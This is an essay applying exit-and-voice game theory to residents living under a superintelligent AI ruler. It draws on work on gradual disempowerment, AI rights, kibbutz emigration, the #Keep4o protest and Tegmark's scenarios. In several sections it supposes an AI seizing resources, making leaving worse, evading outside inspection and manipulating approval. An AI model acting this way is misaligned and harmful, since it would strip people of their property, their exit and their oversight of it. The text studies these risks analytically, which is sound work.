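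A very productive AI could also make exit affordable by giving every resident a fare, tools and several years' income, at little cost to itself. The grant would make up for the low wages of Hume's peasant and might pay for his language lessons, although it is harder to say whether any grant could replace the AI's own services. It wouldn't help the passenger on the ship unless there was somewhere to land.

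How the grant is given would matter as much as its size. Taylor warns that officials who decide who qualifies for help can abuse that power, and suggests that unconditional benefits avoid part of the problem. By the same reasoning, exit money should go to every resident in advance, without an application, and someone other than the AI should hold it.

The remaining condition, that the abuser must lose something when people leave, is the most likely to fail. A bad school loses funding when pupils leave, and a town loses taxes when residents do. An AI could try to give itself something to lose, perhaps by promising each leaver a share of its land or computing power, as Taylor's parents take a share of the school budget. But residents might have no way to collect that share if the AI later decided to break its promise. Without such an arrangement, an AI that didn't benefit from a resident's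 presence would lose nothing when she left, however generous her travel grant.

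## The view that leaving has no force against a ruler that does not need its subjects

Taylor's condition is that a potential abuser must lose something when people leave. A formal model from political science has a similar condition, that the threat to leave protects a person only if the ruler would lose more from her departure than it would gain by mistreating her.

### A game between a ruler and a subject

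The model comes from Clark, Golder and Golder (2017). *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* keeps Hirschman's exit and voice but changes the situation that prompts them. In Hirschman's account, managers let a service decline by accident and would like to hear about it. In the model, a government has deliberately taken something from a citizen, for example by raising her taxes or removing a civil right. She wants it back, and the government already knows what it took.

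With a ruler in place of the government and a subject in place of the citizen, the game has four quantities:

- The benefit is whatever the ruler takes. It is worth 1 to whichever side holds it, and this sets the scale for everything else.
- E is what the subject gets by leaving. The scale puts staying and accepting the loss at 0, so E is positive if leaving is better than that and negative if it is worse. In the notation used earlier for the cost of leaving, E is O − C − S, with S measured after the ruler has taken the benefit.
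- L is what the ruler gains from a subject who stays, such as her taxes, her work or her political support. It is always above 0.
- c is what it costs the subject to use voice, in time, money or the risk of prison. It is also above 0.

The subject moves first. She can leave, complain, or stay and say nothing. Clark and colleagues call the last choice loyalty, though they don't mean the affection that Hirschman had in mind. If she complains, the ruler either gives the benefit back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave or stay.

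| How the game ends | Subject gets | Ruler gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and the ruler gives the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, the ruler ignores her and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the ruler ignores her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

The game can be solved by working backwards from the last decision. A subject whom the ruler has ignored has already lost c, so she leaves only if E > 0. When E > 0, she has what Clark and colleagues call a credible exit threat.

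The ruler can foresee this when it hears her complaint. If E ≤ 0, it knows she will stay whatever it does. It gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving the benefit back, so it ignores her, however valuable she is. If E > 0, she will leave if ignored. The ruler gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving the benefit back, so it gives the benefit back only if L > 1.

A ruler is dependent if it would lose more from the subject's departure than it gains by taking from her (L > 1), and autonomous otherwise (L ≤ 1).

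Complaining to an autonomous ruler would lower the subject's payoff by c and achieve nothing, so she leaves if she has somewhere better to go. A dependent ruler would give in, and complaining would bring her 1 − c, so she complains if E, the value of life outside, is no more than that. If E is higher, she leaves even though the ruler would have backed down. Clark and colleagues think this helps to explain why wealthy people under repressive governments so often emigrate when they could have forced a concession.

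A dependent ruler that expects to give the benefit back has little reason to take it. Clark and colleagues therefore extended the game by letting the ruler first decide whether to take the benefit. If it doesn't, the subject keeps 1 and the ruler gets L. If it does, the game continues as before, except that a complaint now also lowers the ruler's payoff. They assume E < 1 here, because otherwise the subject would leave however well the ruler treated her.

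The table shows the equilibria of both versions, meaning the outcomes when each side does the best it can at every step, given what the other will do.

| Conditions | Basic game: the ruler has already taken the benefit | Extended game: the ruler first decides whether to take it |
|---|---|---|
| E > 0 and L ≤ 1 | She leaves at once, because it would ignore a complaint | It takes the benefit and she leaves |
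| E > 0, L > 1 and E ≤ 1 − c | She complains and it gives the benefit back | It takes nothing |
| E > 0, L > 1 and E > 1 − c | She leaves at once, though it would have given the benefit back | It takes nothing |
| E ≤ 0, whatever L is | She stays and says nothing | It takes the benefit and she stays |

The subject keeps her benefit only if she can credibly threaten to leave and the ruler depends on her. Being needed is not enough, because a landlord who would be ruined without his serfs can still take their grain if they can't leave the estate.

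The game simplifies a good deal by treating the subject as one person or a group that has already organised itself, and critics object that this leaves out how people come to act together. But it favours the right to leave by assuming that the ruler honours a formal exit right, so nobody ever stops the subject at the border. The question is then how much the subject gains from that right.

### What the same way out is worth under different rulers

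Suppose the benefit is a spring on a resident's land, which her ruler could divert to cool its computers. Let E = 0.3 and c = 0.2. If she lost the water, she would be somewhat better off leaving than staying, but much worse off than she is now.

Under a ruler with L = 2, she keeps the spring. If the ruler diverted it, she would complain, because a successful complaint would bring her 0.8, compared with 0.3 for leaving and 0 for silence. The ruler would give in, because ignoring her would leave it with 1, while giving in would leave it with 2 minus whatever it loses by dealing with the complaint. It can avoid even that loss by not diverting the spring, so she keeps 1 without having to leave or even mention that she could.

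Now let L = 0.1. If the ruler diverts the spring and she complains, it gets 1 from ignoring her and 0.1 from giving the water back, so it ignores her. She would then leave with 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so she does better to leave at once with 0.3. The ruler foresees this and diverts the spring anyway, because it prefers 1 to 0.1.

If she had no way out, with E = 0, both rulers would take the water and she would end up with 0. The right to leave is therefore worth 1 to her under the dependent ruler and 0.3 under the autonomous one, where 0.3 is the value of life outside. If life outside improved until E was 0.6, the right would be worth twice as much to her under the autonomous ruler, but only because she would be leaving for a better place, not because the ruler would behave differently.

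An escape worth 0.3 may matter enormously to someone whose ruler has taken everything else, but the right to leave no longer benefits people who stay if the ruler does not need them. A resident who would never leave is still safer under a ruler that depends on its subjects, because she could leave, whereas under an autonomous ruler thousands of her neighbours can leave without making her any safer.

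In an earlier model, from *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006), the leaders of a state choose how much to take instead of taking all or nothing. They leave unorganised citizens with exactly what leaving would be worth to them, so nobody leaves. A resident whose exit is worth 0.3 would get 0.3 without having to leave, but that is no more than the autonomous ruler's victim gets in the other game.

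Human rulers also know less than the ruler in this example. Clark and colleagues show that if a government depends on its citizens but can't tell who is able to leave, people with nowhere to go may win concessions by bluffing. A farmer can threaten to sell his farm and emigrate, and the minister may not know that no other country will take him. A superintelligence that held the farmer's accounts, medical records and letters could probably work out that he was bluffing. If it didn't need its subjects, it would ignore his threat whether or not he was bluffing.

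### Why a superintelligence might not need people

Human rulers have usually needed a good deal from their subjects. Clark and colleagues give the example of seventeenth-century England, where the crown wanted money for its wars. Wool producers, merchants and financiers held a growing share of the country's wealth, in forms that were easier to hide or move than fields of grain. Monarchs who had once taken what they wanted now had to listen to these people to get revenue from them.

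*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* uses the game to explain the political resource curse, the tendency of governments that depend on revenue from oil or copper to be authoritarian. A government that can sell oil has less need to tax its citizens, so it has less need to bargain with them. On this account, the risk of authoritarianism depends on the share of a government's revenue that comes from oil rather than the amount of oil in the ground.

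Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could do the same thing to every state, and more thoroughly. Economies and governments serve people, they say, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Labour has received about 60% of US income for more than a century. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they built schools and extended political rights partly to get good ones. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much this need protects them, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

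If AI systems do most of the work, a state can fund itself by taxing AI profits. It can also automate its police and army. Even dictators have so far needed human guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and a government that goes too far risks an uprising. Automated forces would not refuse for that reason, and good enough surveillance could let the state stop a protest before it began. A generous state income would not restore people's influence, because they would depend on a state that did not need them.

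Kulveit and colleagues describe many AI systems gradually replacing people in human institutions, each perhaps doing what its owner asked, rather than one superintelligence in charge of everything. Their argument also rests on history and incentives, since no state has yet stopped needing its people. Oil states come closest, but even they employ human soldiers and clerks. Still, the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a society where one AI already grows the food, runs the courts and guards the border. L for an ordinary resident of such a society could be close to 0.

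Governments don't always turn on people they no longer need for revenue. Clark and colleagues point out that Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States all earned large sums from natural resources and remained democracies. These countries already had institutions that could hold their governments to account when the money arrived. This suggests that people could protect themselves by building such institutions while a superintelligence still needed them. But Norway's parliament, courts and tax office all rely on people who could refuse to cooperate with a government that ignored the law, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over these jobs.

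A new superintelligence might need people for some years to build its power stations and repair its machines, and it might treat them very well during that time. In the example of the spring, the ruler's L would start at 2 and fall to 0.1. A promise made in the early years could be sincere and still give residents little protection later. Clark and colleagues observe that people who expect a ruler to become autonomous may withdraw their investments early, since its promises about the future aren't credible. A cautious resident might likewise want to leave, or at least get title to some land outside, while the AI still had a reason to bargain.

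A ruler can also depend on some subjects and not on others. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments looked after the parts of the economy that relied on advanced technology and skilled people, who could leave, while preying on the general population. A superintelligence might similarly need a few hundred specialists whose work it couldn't yet replace. They might sincerely tell visitors that the AI listens to them and that anyone who dislikes the place can leave.

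### The incentive to spoil the outside

Clark and colleagues treat E as fixed and don't analyse a ruler that can lower it by making it harder to leave or making life outside worse. But their payoffs show how much such a ruler could gain.

When the autonomous ruler with L = 0.1 diverts the spring, the resident leaves and the ruler ends up with 1. If the ruler first pushes E down to 0 or below, she will stay even after it diverts the spring. The ruler then gets 1 + L = 1.1, and she gets 0 instead of 0.3.

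The dependent ruler would gain even more from spoiling the outside. With L = 2 and a resident who could leave, it takes nothing and gets 2. Once she has nowhere to go, it can take the spring and still keep her, for a total of 3. In general, spoiling the outside is worth L to an autonomous ruler and 1 to a dependent one, and an autonomous ruler's L is never more than 1. East Germany, which relied on its workers, had this kind of motive for building the Berlin Wall. Making a superintelligence dependent on people would therefore give it a reason to treat them well if they can leave, but it would also give it a stronger reason to prevent them from leaving than an autonomous ruler would have.

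By the same calculation, a superintelligence with no use for people would gain almost nothing by keeping them. If L is 0.001, it would not give up even 0.01 to make the outside worse. This is a point in favour of a formal exit right under a very autonomous ruler, which may have no motive to break it.

Such a ruler could still ruin the outside for other reasons, and residents would lose their escape route as a side effect. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, so that people in a booming economy struggle to afford necessities. If a superintelligence dammed a river to power its computers, the farms downstream might fail even if it had never considered who might want to move there. It might also ruin the outside because it worried that people beyond its control would build a rival AI.

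In Gehlbach's model, leaders always want to make voice harder, but they may leave exit alone because making it worse gives people more to gain by organising. This restraint is weak if the leaders hardly mind losing their people, since organised citizens then have little to bargain with. An agreement with a superintelligence would have to directly protect the world outside the society, for example by putting certain land and water off limits to the AI. Observers could check whether the AI had kept to such a clause, but the residents would still need some way to enforce it.

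### A ruler that does not want what it could take

Someone who trusted the AI could object that the game assumes a greedy ruler. A well-aligned superintelligence, one whose goals fit what people want, would see no gain in diverting a resident's spring if this made her miserable.

The game can accommodate this objection with one change, which Clark and colleagues don't make. The spring is still worth 1 to the resident, but it is now worth b to the ruler. The ruler then depends on her if L > b, because it would lose more from her departure than it would gain from the spring.

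If b is below 0, the ruler prefers her to have the water. It leaves the spring alone even if she can't go anywhere, because taking it would bring the ruler L + b, which is less than L. The AI's good values protect her, and the right to leave adds nothing to her safety. She might still want the right as insurance, in case the AI's values change or turn out to be worse than everyone thought. But if b then rises above L, the right gives her only E, the value of whatever is outside by then.

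The right helps her most when b is above 0 but below L. Suppose the AI has so much water that her spring is worth only 0.05 to it, while her presence is worth 0.1. The AI lets her keep the spring if she can leave, and takes it if she can't. A superintelligence might therefore need people very little and still respond to their threats to leave, provided it needed their property even less. This weakens the view that exit is useless against any ruler so powerful. It also means that the right's worth depends on how much the AI values people's presence compared with their property, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

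### Trade that keeps both sides dependent

Another answer is that the AI would still need people even if it were selfish. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They think trade could prevent a war between humans and AIs with conflicting goals.

They model the danger as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off in peace. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Enforceable contracts also let the two sides trade, and each gains 3 from every exchange. An attack ends the game, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could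 have won by a surprise attack.

The sum leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, but that is true only for a patient trader. If each exchange counts for 1% less than the one before, no number of exchanges will bring the total above 300. Their figures are only illustrations, though, and an AI that traded thousands of times a day might discount each exchange by very little.

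Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain what people could sell to an AI that does everything better than they do. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. In the same way, an AI whose goal was to discover as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers, so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

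An AI would have reason to hire humans only if it were short of something that people don't use up. An AI short of computer chips might hire them, because people can live without chips. An AI short of energy would not, because people need energy too, and the AI could do the same job with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve, and that the rights they propose will do little good once human labour has no value.

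If trade does continue, it raises L in Clark and colleagues' game and gives the right to leave force. The right would also be most valuable in this case, because a ruler that needs workers has no reason to pay them properly if they can't leave. Salib and Goldstein assume that courts will enforce a contract against either side. But in a society run by a superintelligence, a technician whom the AI refused to pay would have to sue it in its own court, so her ability to take her skills elsewhere might be her main protection.

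The AI is under pressure when people can withhold their work, and leaving the territory is only one way to do that. A technician might not have to move, because the AI's computers would also go unrepaired if she stayed at home and stopped working. Clark and colleagues define exit broadly enough to include working less or investing elsewhere. If she moved to a village across the border but could do the same repairs remotely, the AI would lose very little, although her wages would make the village a better place to live.

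### A ruler that wants approval

A superintelligence might want something other than work from people. Clark and colleagues include political support and legitimacy in L, so an AI that cared enough about human approval could be a dependent ruler even if it never again needed humans to repair it. Its designers might have trained it to care, or it might have decided that it ought to govern by consent.

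Whether the right to leave would restrain an AI that wants its subjects' approval depends on what kind of approval it wants. Suppose it wants a high approval rate among its residents, and 80 out of 100 approve. If the 20 critics leave, the rate rises to 100%. This AI would gladly honour the right to leave, and might even pay its critics to go, but their departure would give it no reason to improve. For exit to restrain it, the AI would have to count each departure as a failure. It would also have to care whether approval is freely given, since an AI that only liked to hear praise could get more of it by making life outside unbearable and rewarding compliments.

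An AI that minded disapproval might respond to complaints even from people who couldn't leave. Suppose that ignoring a justified complaint lowers the ruler's payoff by d, through lost approval or something like a bad conscience. The ruler then gets 1 + L − d from ignoring a resident who has nowhere to go and L from giving in, so it gives in if d > 1. Clark and colleagues find that voice is powerless without exit, but in their game the ruler can't avoid any of the loss from a complaint by giving in. Here the AI's wish for approval would protect the residents, who would appeal to that wish through voice.

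### Outsiders with something to withhold

A ruler that doesn't need its subjects may still need someone else. Clark and colleagues discuss governments that live on foreign aid. These governments depend less on their citizens than governments that live on taxes, but they depend on their donors. The donors have a credible exit threat because they can stop paying, and they can use that threat on the citizens' behalf.

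Pressure from aid donors has a mixed record. Clark and colleagues cite studies that find an association between aid and democratic reform after the Cold War but not during it. They explain the difference by arguing that a donor that needs a dictator as an ally can't credibly threaten to abandon him. Even when pressure succeeds, the reforms tend to be limited. Governments allow opposition parties to exist but keep them weak, and they often stop or reverse the reforms when the aid is interrupted.

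A superintelligence might likewise rely on a foreign state for chips or on another AI for minerals. If the supplier cared how the residents lived and could afford to lose the business, it might get them better treatment than they could get by leaving. Its threat to stop trading would have to be believable even when the trade was profitable, and it would need to check more than what was easy to inspect. An AI that wanted to satisfy its supplier with little effort could open the border on inspection days and keep diverting the springs.

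## The view that a say matters more than a way out

A foreign supplier might protect the residents, but it would not give them any say in how the AI governs. On another view of the agreement, humans should bargain for that say first, perhaps through an elected assembly that can block the AI's plans. They should treat the right to leave as less important, or even as a threat to their say. The arguments for this view come from work on schools, communes, federations and today's AI services, so they have to be extended to apply to a superintelligence.

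### Losing the critics first

The economist Milton Friedman complained that parents who disliked a school had to work through "cumbrous political channels". He wanted to give them vouchers so they could express their views by moving their children to another school. Hirschman replied in his 1970 book that someone with less training in economics might suppose "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

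Hirschman worried that schools would lose the parents best able to campaign against bad teaching, much as the Nigerian railway lost its most demanding customers. Those parents can often pay for another school, and officials face less pressure once those parents leave. He also thought people could lose the art of voice if leaving was always easier. He later accepted that departures and protest can increase together, as in East Germany in 1989, so easy exit doesn't always silence a population.

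The Israeli kibbutzim offer a partial test. In a traditional kibbutz, members owned everything in common and shared income equally, whatever work they did. Anyone could leave, but they left their share of the property behind. Because an engineer could earn more in the city than a kitchen worker could, economists expected the most productive members to go first. Early studies didn't find this. One followed a high-school class for seven years and found no difference in tested talent between those who left and those who stayed.

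The economist Ran Abramitzky (2004), in *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, used better census data, which tracked the same people from 1983 to 1995. Of 3,768 people who lived on a kibbutz in 1983, 986 had left by 1995. He had enough information to analyse 1,655 of the original group, including 397 leavers, and estimated how each characteristic changed the chance of leaving when the others stayed the same. A high-school education raised that chance from about 20% to 30%. Managers and people in academic occupations were nine percentage points more likely to leave than people in middling jobs, and unskilled workers were nine points less likely.

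These effects are large for individuals, but they changed the population much less. Among the people Abramitzky analysed, 54% of the leavers had finished high school, compared with 48% of the stayers. Ignoring newcomers, the departures lowered the share with a high school education only from about 49% to 48%. But Hirschman's warning is about a few people whose complaints carry weight, and an average can hide their loss. The secretary of one kibbutz said in 2001 that it had "lost some of the best and brightest of our young adults". The census recorded schooling and jobs but not who spoke up at meetings, so the study shows that skilled people left first but not whether the best critics did.

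By 2003, only 39 of the 268 kibbutzim were still completely egalitarian, and most of the others had begun to reward members who earned more. Abramitzky sees this as a rational response to the loss of skilled people, although a debt crisis in the 1980s had also put the kibbutzim under pressure. If he is right, exit did influence the people in charge, because they needed their engineers. But the reforms favored the engineers, and a kitchen worker who had counted on an equal share got less.

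Shared property slowed the brain drain from kibbutzim. In *The Limits of Equality* (2007), Abramitzky compared 184 kibbutzim after a government programme against inflation had left some with much heavier debts than others, largely because of luck in the timing of their loans. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and were more likely to keep equal sharing. An increase of one standard deviation in wealth raised the likelihood of keeping it from 12% to 24%. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that people who leave can take their brains with them but not their houses, and that the brain drain would have been worse if leaving had cost less. This complicates the case for having a superintelligence give every resident a generous grant for leaving, because the grant would help the people who go but weaken one of the things that might keep their most capable neighbours from leaving too.

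### Why people with no way out may organise

The political scientist Leonard Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that citizens can gain power when leaving is hard. In Clark and colleagues' game, a complaint works only if the person complaining could leave. Schoppa accepts that this follows from their assumptions, but objects that Clark and colleagues treat the citizens as already organised. He thinks that how people come to organise is central to politics, and that being unable to leave helps them do it.

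He borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether it is safe to raise the price of water fivefold. The city's residents need water to live and can't buy it more cheaply elsewhere. Every household would gain if a huge protest brought the price down, but a household that joins a small one may be punished for nothing, so each will join only if it expects enough others to. A shock that hits everyone at once can change those expectations within days, because each household knows that its neighbours are in the same trouble. It also helps if neighbours know each other well, which is more likely where people seldom move away.

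A small calculation, which is not Schoppa's, shows how a way out can weaken a protest. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a resident, leaving is worth E, and staying and putting up with the loss is worth 0. The protest costs her c if it fails and nothing if it succeeds, and she can still leave afterwards. If E is between 0 and 1, and she thinks the protest has a chance p of succeeding, she joins when

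p + (1 − p)(E − c) > E, or p > c / (1 − E + c).

Suppose a resident is deciding whether to join a protest. Success is worth 1 to her, and failure would leave her worse off by 0.5 (c = 0.5). If she has nowhere better to go (E = 0), she joins if she thinks the protest has more than a 33% chance of success. If leaving is worth 0.8 to her (E = 0.8), she joins only if she thinks the chance is above 71%. Her neighbours make the same calculation, and each one who stays at home lowers the chance of success for the rest.

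Sometimes people don't find protest a burden at all. Hirschman (1980), in an article also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, recalls that many people found it fulfilling in itself to join the protests in 1970, after American troops invaded Cambodia and the National Guard shot students at Kent State University. In the calculation, c then falls to 0, and the resident joins however small the chance of success.

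Even a well-organised group needs a ruler that responds. Clark and colleagues assume that the ruler knows everything relevant and loses whatever the citizens win. Schoppa relaxes both assumptions. A ruler who doesn't know how much people will bear might double the price of water, then triple it, and retreat at the first signs of organised anger. A greedy king still wants his peasants to keep enough seed for next year, so he benefits from hearing that they are about to eat it. Schoppa cites a study of agricultural societies by Ahmed and Stasavage, which found that rulers were more likely to set up councils where they had difficulty judging how much tax farmers could afford, for example because the soil varied from place to place.

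### The trouble with a mediocre exit

Schoppa concludes that rulers respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. Imagine a city of 1,000 people in which a protest needs 700 to succeed. If nobody can leave, enough people have a reason to join. If everybody can leave easily, a ruler who needs them must treat them well even without a protest. But if only 400 can leave, and they do, the other 600 are stuck there and too few to win. Unless the ruler badly needs the 400, those who remain will probably keep quiet.

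Taylor also thinks that people are worst off when leaving is neither very hard nor very easy, and he would make it easier until even the poorest could do it. Schoppa doubts that leaving most public services can be made that easy. Few parents will send a small child across a city to a better school, and many areas have only a handful of hospitals. A reform that makes leaving only somewhat easier could therefore make people worse off than no reform. Schoppa derives all this from theory, however, and calls for experiments and observational studies to test it, without which nobody can tell how easy leaving has to become before it helps.

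Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the member governments of a federation all gain if they keep the rules, though each would rather break them a little. They deter each other by threatening to break the rules in return, which hurts everyone for a while. A member that could do tolerably well outside would leave rather than endure a severe punishment, so the others have to threaten a milder one. In the simplest version of the model, halving the punishment doubles the rule-breaking. The federation then produces less, and even the member that could leave is worse off. An exit option helps the member that has it only if leaving is better than belonging to a federation that works well.

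Human communities under a superintelligence might face this problem if they bargained together. Suppose ten towns agree to stop repairing the AI's machines until it reopens a hospital. The strike will be hard on all of them, and a town with even a mediocre place to move to may leave in the second week. If the other nine expect this, they may never start the strike. Bednar advises governments to make leaving as difficult as possible when the union is worth more than life outside it, but that is hard to recommend to people who don't yet know how a superintelligence will treat them.

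### The protest to keep GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made under the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o, usually for work, and 27% described an attachment to it as a companion or friend, with some posts describing both.

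Lai also used lists of phrases to test whether people who wrote about losing a choice were more likely to demand rights. Language about rights, consent or fair treatment appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 15% of the others. It appeared in 52% of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced". Posts about grief and betrayal showed no clear pattern like this. Many people were sad to lose the model, but demands for rights were more common among those who felt that OpenAI had imposed the loss on them.

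Lai thinks users turned to protest partly because they saw no way to leave. Many had built ChatGPT into their work or studies. Those who had lost a companion often believed it could exist only on GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one of them wrote. When an earlier companion app called Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services, but few people posting under #Keep4o described doing so.

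Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the feedback, and the company restored GPT-4o as an optional "legacy" model. It still retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protesters had delayed the retirement but gained no say in the later decision.

The episode fits Schoppa's argument but is a weak test of it. Someone who cancelled a subscription and moved to a competitor had little reason to post under #Keep4o, so the posts don't show how many people left. OpenAI also had rivals and needed paying customers, so its managers may have listened because they feared cancellations, as Clark and colleagues would expect.

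### A choice of rules and a share in making them

Lazar would think that unhappy users lacked something even if they could all have switched to an equally good service, because they would still have been choosing among rules that other people had made. He judges power over people by its effect on their freedom from wrongful interference, their standing as equals, and their collective self-determination, meaning that they jointly shape the terms on which they live. A ruler that tells its subjects to accept its terms or leave may respect their freedom, but it doesn't treat them as equals, and it alone sets the terms.

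The difference between having a say and being able to leave matters most for things that people can only have together. If a superintelligence plans to flood a valley and the village in it, the right to leave lets each family move before the water arrives. But it gives them no say in the decision, and the village will be lost when its families scatter. Lazar also points out that one person's refusal may count for little when other people's choices settle the outcome. If most of a town agrees to let the AI record its conversations, a woman who refuses will still be recorded whenever she talks to neighbours who agreed.

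Lazar therefore bases authority on people's chances to resist. If they could vote against a ruler, protest or disobey without suffering much for it, and they choose not to, that suggests they accept its rule to some extent. Human law makes such resistance possible almost by accident, because officials have to publish a law before people can follow it, and anyone can then break it openly and invite others to join in. In Pre-Emptopolis, his virtual city where unwanted acts are impossible, people could resist only in the ways its rulers had chosen to allow. Lazar adds that protesters learn to trust each other by turning up in person at some risk, which a message on a screen can't replace. He is writing about online platforms and current AI, but his argument suggests that people living under a superintelligence would need, besides an assembly, places to meet that the AI did not run and something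 they could refuse to do.

### Whether voice would work on a superintelligence

Residents could have a say in how the society is run and still change nothing, because having a say helps only if they know what to ask for and the AI has some reason to grant it.

As Rost points out, people may be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, and this is as much a problem for an assembly as for a single voter. Hirschman discusses a milder version of the problem, in which buyers know far less than sellers, as patients do when they buy drugs. He accepts that neither exit nor voice is likely to protect such buyers well, and that they need public regulation or sellers who police themselves. A superintelligence at the head of a society would have no regulator above it, so people would have to rely on it to police itself.

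However, Hirschman thinks voice is especially useful when the people providing a service don't know how to do it well either. His example is day care for small children, which parents wanted before anyone knew what made it good. Providers could learn much more from detailed complaints than from a parent silently taking a child away. A superintelligence might be in a similar position on some questions. It could know far more medicine than a dying man and still have to ask him whether he would prefer another month in hospital or a week at home.

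Complaints would matter much less than Schoppa suggests if the AI already knew how people felt. In his account, a ruler who is unsure of the public mood learns from the first signs of unrest. An AI that read everyone's messages might see the unrest coming before the residents did, and might head it off by offering the best organiser a job in another town. Schoppa grants that if a ruler knows everything and gains only what its citizens lose, the citizens must be able to threaten it, for example with rebellion or defeat at an election. Those threats would mean little to an AI that had automated its police and did not need anyone's vote.

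Residents would probably lose the ability to understand the AI's plans before they lost the leverage to oppose them. An AI could surpass its human advisers in economics or law while it still needed people to build its power stations. During those years, residents could cause real trouble by striking, but they might not know which demands were worth a strike, or the AI might talk them out of it. This favours demands that are easy to check, such as a veto on the use of certain land, over demands that require people to judge the AI's plans. Once the AI no longer needed their work, even a perfectly informed complaint would depend on its goodwill.

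The case for having a say is strongest in the early years, when people could still use it to win things that leaving can't provide and to secure the terms on which they might leave later. If their say later stops having any influence, a right to leave may be worth more, because residents could still use it to reach whatever life there was outside.

The right to a say and the right to leave can also protect each other. A resident who can leave is safer when she criticises the AI's courts, and from outside she can publish what her friends are afraid to. If the AI closes a road to the border, people inside have to notice and object, but if the boldest residents have already left, there may be nobody willing to do so. Letting people who leave keep their votes, as many countries do for their emigrants, would reduce this loss, and so would letting them return. Residents would have to secure both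 of these guarantees while the AI still needed something from them.

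## Where people could go

Residents who threaten to leave, or who hope to keep a vote after leaving, need somewhere else to live. People under a superintelligence might have four kinds of places to go, which differ in who admits newcomers and who protects them.

| Destination | Who controls entry | Who provides security | Kind of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another community under the same AI | The AI, perhaps with the community | The AI | Internal |
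| A territory kept free of advanced AI | Its residents, if the AI lets people reach them | Its residents, within whatever limits the AI respects | Full, if the AI gives up its authority there |
| The jurisdiction of a rival AI | The rival | The rival | Full exit from the first AI, but not from rule by AI |
| A settlement off Earth | Whoever runs the ships and the airlocks | Whoever runs the settlement, helped by distance | Full, if the AI runs neither the ships nor the air supply |

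### Another community under the same superintelligence

The physicist Max Tegmark sketches 12 futures with advanced AI in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the one he calls the benevolent dictator, a single superintelligence runs the world and has divided Earth into sectors. There are sectors for learning, art and parties, and many religions have their own. People can move between sectors whenever they want, using the AI's hypersonic transport. The AI also teaches every child that the other sectors exist and that anyone may move to them, much as Alexander's UniGov does.

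This is a generous right of internal exit, since the AI provides information, transport and a place to live. Moving can even replace punishment. For example, if two women fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality, the AI lets them choose between prison and leaving the sector forever. If they leave, they lose any old friends who stay behind. The AI doesn't offer this choice to people in the prison sector.

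In every sector, the AI forbids people to harm others, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence, and it limits how many children they have. Everyone wears a bracelet that can monitor, sedate or kill them, and moving to another sector doesn't remove it. In Tegmark's scenario, some residents wish humans had more freedom to shape their society, but they keep this to themselves because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

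The AI already controls the land and energy, so it can make a sector for almost any taste. In the traditional sector, people grow their own food as their ancestors did, but without fear of famine or disease. Presumably the AI would step in if the harvest failed. A family there might go for years without noticing the AI and still be entirely under its rule. If the AI tightened the universal rules, the change would immediately apply to that family and to everyone in every other sector.

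### A territory kept free of advanced AI

Another of Tegmark's futures, the libertarian utopia, has human-only zones. Many competing superintelligences own most of the land set aside for machines, and their only law is the protection of private property. Early on, some groups of people agreed never to sell property in their zones to non-humans. They also banned machines as intelligent as humans, along with people who have enhanced their bodies with technology. Life there is much like life today, but richer and healthier.

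A small fraction of humanity has chosen to live in these zones. Tegmark doesn't say whether people who leave may come back, but the ban on enhancement would make it difficult for some of them. A woman who got a brain implant while away would presumably need to have it removed first. If she had uploaded her mind to a computer, she would have no human body to bring back.

How much land a zone needs depends on how its people live. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. At that rate, 10,000 people would need about 20 square kilometres of fields, or more if they farmed without modern fertilisers. They would also need pasture, water, and woodland or solar panels for energy.

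The zones' security depends on the AIs respecting human property, and Tegmark asks why they should, when humans have nothing else the AIs need. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AIs will respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that humans owe their existence to their DNA and still use birth control, which keeps that DNA from being passed on.

AIs that respected property could still end up with the land. They could offer owners a life of luxury in return for it, or persuade residents to campaign to change the rules on land sales. Tegmark thinks that even a committed opponent of technology might sell some land to save a sick child. Birth rates might also fall until nobody was left, without the AIs causing the decline.

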